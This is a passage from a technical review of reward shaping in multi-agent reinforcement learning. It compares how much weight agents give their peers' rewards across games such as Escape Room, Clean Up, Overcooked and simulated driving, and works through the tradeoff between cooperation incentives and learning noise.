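Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either agent's weight enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. If either agent's weight w is high enough that hunting is the better choice even beside a forager, joint hunting is the only stable outcome. This requires w to be at least (m − g)/(c − g). In the game from their experiments, c equals m, so this bound is 1, and equal concern for both players does not guarantee joint hunting. In their simulations, policy-gradient learners reached joint hunting more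 often when one agent was prosocial, and making both prosocial added little.

Larger groups gave mixed results. With five agents, one prosocial agent helped greatly if the others interacted only with it, in a star-shaped network. When all the agents played each other, even several prosocial agents sometimes made no difference. They also sometimes made no difference in a game where each agent chooses an effort level and the lowest effort sets the benefit for all, because extra effort is wasted if any other agent chooses a lower level.

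The gains for pairs come from incentives. The proof uses exact payoffs, so there is no noise to remove. Subtracting a baseline from a selfish agent's reward would leave its threshold at 0.9.

### Caring about rewards that an agent cannot see

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, test agents in a game where a selfish agent gains nothing by helping. In Escape Room, each of five agents can stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent that pulls receives −1, and if at least three agents pull in the same step, every agent at the door receives 10. The highest total reward is 17, with three agents pulling and two at the door. Selfish learners never learned to pull the lever, because their own reward for pulling is always −1.

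Agents that also valued their peers' average outcome reached 17, even without seeing the peers' rewards. During training, each agent sees what its peers observe and do, and it estimates their rewards using a learned model of its own reward. An agent that has received 10 at the open door therefore gives the same score to a peer standing there. The method can add these scores to the agent's reward or use them to weight its policy updates.

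This answers the objection that peer signals such as the one in Cooperative Reward Shaping require an agent to know its peers' reward rules. It doesn't make the signal steadier, since the scores still depend on what the peers do.

The method also worked in two larger games, with eight runs per setting. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns them nothing. Agents that estimated their peers' rewards produced about as much as agents that saw the true rewards. The totals stayed close even when two of the five agents valued apples twice as highly as the others, which made the estimates wrong. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing back in a patch once agents strip it bare. The best of the estimating agents doubled the selfish learners' total, but agents with the true rewards did better still.

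Incentives are the reason the agents cooperated at all in Escape Room. In the version of the method where agents used the scores to weight their updates, they fell further behind agents with true rewards as the group grew, because an average over more peers changes less with any one agent's action.

### Giving the helper a share of the credit

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) changed only who received the credit in the cooking game Overcooked. In the kitchen it used, a counter separates two chefs, so a supplier has to pass onions across to a cook, who puts them in the pot. The chefs split the reward of 20 for each correct soup equally. They also receive small rewards for intermediate steps, such as 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot.

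When the chefs shared the intermediate rewards equally, they earned 65.6 per episode on average, or about three soups. When each reward went only to the chef who performed the step, they earned 0.4. Each average covers five training runs.

The unshared version had another fault, because the cook could earn a bonus for collecting soups that were worthless to deliver. A second test avoided this problem by starting from a reward program that a language model had revised to remove the bonus. In that program, a placement by the cook gave 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. Giving all 6 to the cook left the team's total unchanged, but the return fell by 67.7 points, again to 0.4. Useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

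Without a share of the cook's reward, the supplier lost its immediate reason to pass onions. It would still have received half the reward for each delivery, but the agents rarely deliver anything early in training. Noise can't explain this result, because removing the share made the supplier's signal cleaner. The result applies only to learners that keep a separate reward for each agent, because a learner that sums the rewards gets the same total either way.

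### Help that the peer never sees

Sharing the reward isn't always enough. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards) places two agents in a grid with two locked doors and a single key. An agent receives 0.5 for opening its own door, and both receive another 1 once both doors are open. To earn that shared reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, and the second agent has no way to know that the first dropped the key it finds.

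An agent loses nothing by dropping the key, and both agents gain if the second door opens, so their interests don't conflict. But agents trained with any of the nine learning methods in the first test, including COMA and QMIX, opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

Telling each agent its own last action helped, but only with plain policy-gradient learning. An agent with this information and a memory can connect the shared reward to having dropped the key earlier, though its success still varied widely between runs. Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation by adding a term to the update that accounts for the other agent's learning. A simplified version that uses only the agent's own policy gave the steadiest results.

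Averaged peer rewards would add little here because the difficulty is credit assignment. The peer's 0.5 arrives in the same step as the shared 1, so it would increase the reward without helping to identify which earlier action caused it.

### When sharing goes too far

Driving needs both incentives to cooperate and a signal that a car can learn from. Peng and colleagues trained simulated cars to reach their destinations in five crowded scenes, each starting with 10 to 40 cars. Their method, Coordinated Policy Optimization, gives each car

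cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × average reward of the cars within 10 metres

The angle φ is the car's social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how someone weighs their own outcome against other people's. An angle of 0° is selfish, 90° is altruistic, and 45° corresponds to w = 0.5.

The method also learns the angle. After each round of training, it estimates how a small change in φ would have affected the average reward of all cars on the road, and then adjusts φ in the better direction. It learns a mean and a spread for φ, from which each new car draws its own value. The mean started at 0° and rose gradually during training. The table shows the share of cars that reached their destination, averaged over eight runs:

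| Scene | Own reward only | Nearby cars' average only | All cars' average only | Learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 71% | 66% | 0% | 74% |
| Intersection | 60% | 67% | 0% | 79% |
| Tollgate | 83% | 57% | 0% | 86% |
| Bottleneck | 72% | 72% | 0% | 80% |
| Parking lot | 61% | 6% | 0% | 65% |

At the intersection, where cars have to agree on who goes first, the gain over selfish learning comes from better incentives. Peng and colleagues say that averaging rewards over all cars failed because of low learnability: a car can't connect its own driving with the average reward of dozens of others. Incentives may also have played a part, because a car stops collecting the average when it arrives and leaves the road, so a car that never arrives can collect more.

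The learned mixture uses the same average over all cars, but only to adjust two numbers that every car shares. Data from all the cars help set those two numbers, so noise does less harm than it does in training a whole driving policy.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, separate the two effects more clearly by varying how much agents share. They trained agents on nine games with different reward ratios, where the ratio ρ is the weight of a peer's reward relative to the agent's own. In a team of n agents it corresponds to

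w = ρ(n − 1) / [1 + ρ(n − 1)]

A ratio of 0 gives each agent only its own reward, and a ratio of 1 gives everyone a common reward. These are the average returns in five of the games:

| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Commons Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
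| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Agents that learned only from their own rewards did worst in all nine games, so some peer signal helped in each. In Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away, any move away from a common reward lowered the return.

Clean Up shows the opposite problem. With a common reward, the return was almost half as high as at a ratio of 0.5. Bad incentives can't explain this, because a common reward makes every agent's interest the same as the team's. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward made it easier for agents to work out which of their actions had led to reward. The standard deviation across runs was 340 at the peak, but the gap between the two returns is more than twice that.

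### Altruists that leave the work to others

Strong concern for others can also produce bad incentives. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target angle and subtracted a penalty from its reward:

own reward − k × |target angle − observed angle|

The tangent of the observed angle is the peers' average reward divided by the agent's own, and k sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments used populations of 30 agents, five of which played together in each episode. In some populations all agents had the same target angle, while in others the targets varied around a mean. The games were Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

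| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up total | Clean Up equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In the populations where every agent had a target of 90°, most agents stopped collecting apples for themselves and worked for the others, while a few collected most of the reward. An agent with this target incurs no penalty when it earns nothing and its peers earn something, so this part of its reward favors leaving the apples to others, and it would do so even if the signal had no noise.

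The 45° target has a different weakness. The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so it is 45° whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 100. The agent therefore has a reason to keep rewards equal but little reason to raise them. Mixing in the averaged peer reward with w = 0.5 would give it a reason to do both.

McKee and colleagues attribute the better results of mixed populations to their variety of preferences. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because it included no population in which every agent had a target of 75°. They compared mixed and uniform populations with the same mean target only at 45°. There, mixed populations earned only slightly more, and the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

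### The cost of a higher weight

A higher w brings an agent's interests closer to the group's, but it also exposes every decision to more of the peers' noise. Suppose an agent has four peers, and helping costs it 1 and gives one of them 3. Helping raises the averaged peer reward by 0.75, so the agent prefers to help only if 0.75w is greater than 1 − w, which is true when w is above about 0.57.

The agent also makes decisions that affect nobody else, such as choosing the shorter of two routes, which is worth 1 to itself. Let the peers' rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, so that their average has a standard deviation of 1. The rule of thumb used earlier, 8 × noise² / effect², then gives the number of trials per action that each decision needs:

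| w | Trials to learn the better route | Trials to learn to help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | Never, because not helping pays more |
| 0.6 | 18 | 1,152 |
| 0.7 | 44 | 77 |
| 0.8 | 128 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 648 | 20 |

At w = 0.8, a fully shared reward for five agents, learning the route takes 16 times as many trials as at w = 0.5. At a weight of about 0.73, the two decisions take the same number of trials to learn, just under 60 each. This tradeoff would produce a peak like the one in Clean Up. Replacing the average with a difference reward would cancel the peers' unrelated variation, so a high w would slow learning the route less.

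### Choosing the weight

Game theory can give a minimum for w. Willis and colleagues calculate the largest share of its reward an agent can keep and still do best by cooperating, whatever the others do. The minimum w is one minus that share. It is 1/3 in their versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt. In n-agent games where each act of cooperation raises the group's total, w never needs to exceed (n − 1)/n.

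The minimum weight w also depends on which peers the signal includes. In one of their three-player games, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives 3 to the next player in a circle. With the averaged peer reward, cooperation requires w above 0.4, and with 20 players in the circle it would require w above 0.86. If each agent learned only from the peer that its action affects, the threshold would be 0.25 for any number of players. Leaving irrelevant peers out of the average therefore lowers the weight that cooperation requires, as well as the noise.

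For two agents, Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend a weight w of at most 0.5 on the partner's reward. At 0.5, an agent accepts a loss only if its partner gains at least as much. At 0.8, it would give up almost 4 to bring its partner 1, which leaves the pair worse off.

As at the junction, the minimum weight w can change during training. In Escape Room, if two peers pull the lever and two stand at the door, a third pull raises the averaged peer reward by 5 and lowers the puller's own reward by 1, so pulling is better than staying put for any w above 1/6. If the four peers choose at random, pulling raises the averaged peer reward by only 0.74 on average, and w has to be above 0.57. So a weight that would sustain cooperation among trained agents may be too low to start it.

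By contrast, scaling everyone's rewards equally does no harm, since doubling them all leaves the minimum w unchanged. A fixed bonus for cooperation, however, would have to grow with the rewards. Altmann and colleagues analyse a method in which agents reward each other with tokens of a set value. In their Prisoner's Dilemma example, the token has to be worth at least 1. If all payoffs were ten times larger, it would have to be worth at least 10.

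Designers often find w by experiment. Song and colleagues adjusted it during training, Peng and colleagues learned it, and Guo and colleagues tried five ratios and looked for the smallest one that came within 5% of the best return. All three judged the result by the total or average reward, which can hide unequal shares of the reward and the work. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Clean Up, the group of five agents with the highest total harvested about 1,530 apples, but its poorest member ate none and its two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents that were averse to unequal outcomes and estimated their peers' rewards harvested about 12% less, but each got roughly a fifth of the apples and did roughly a fifth of the work.
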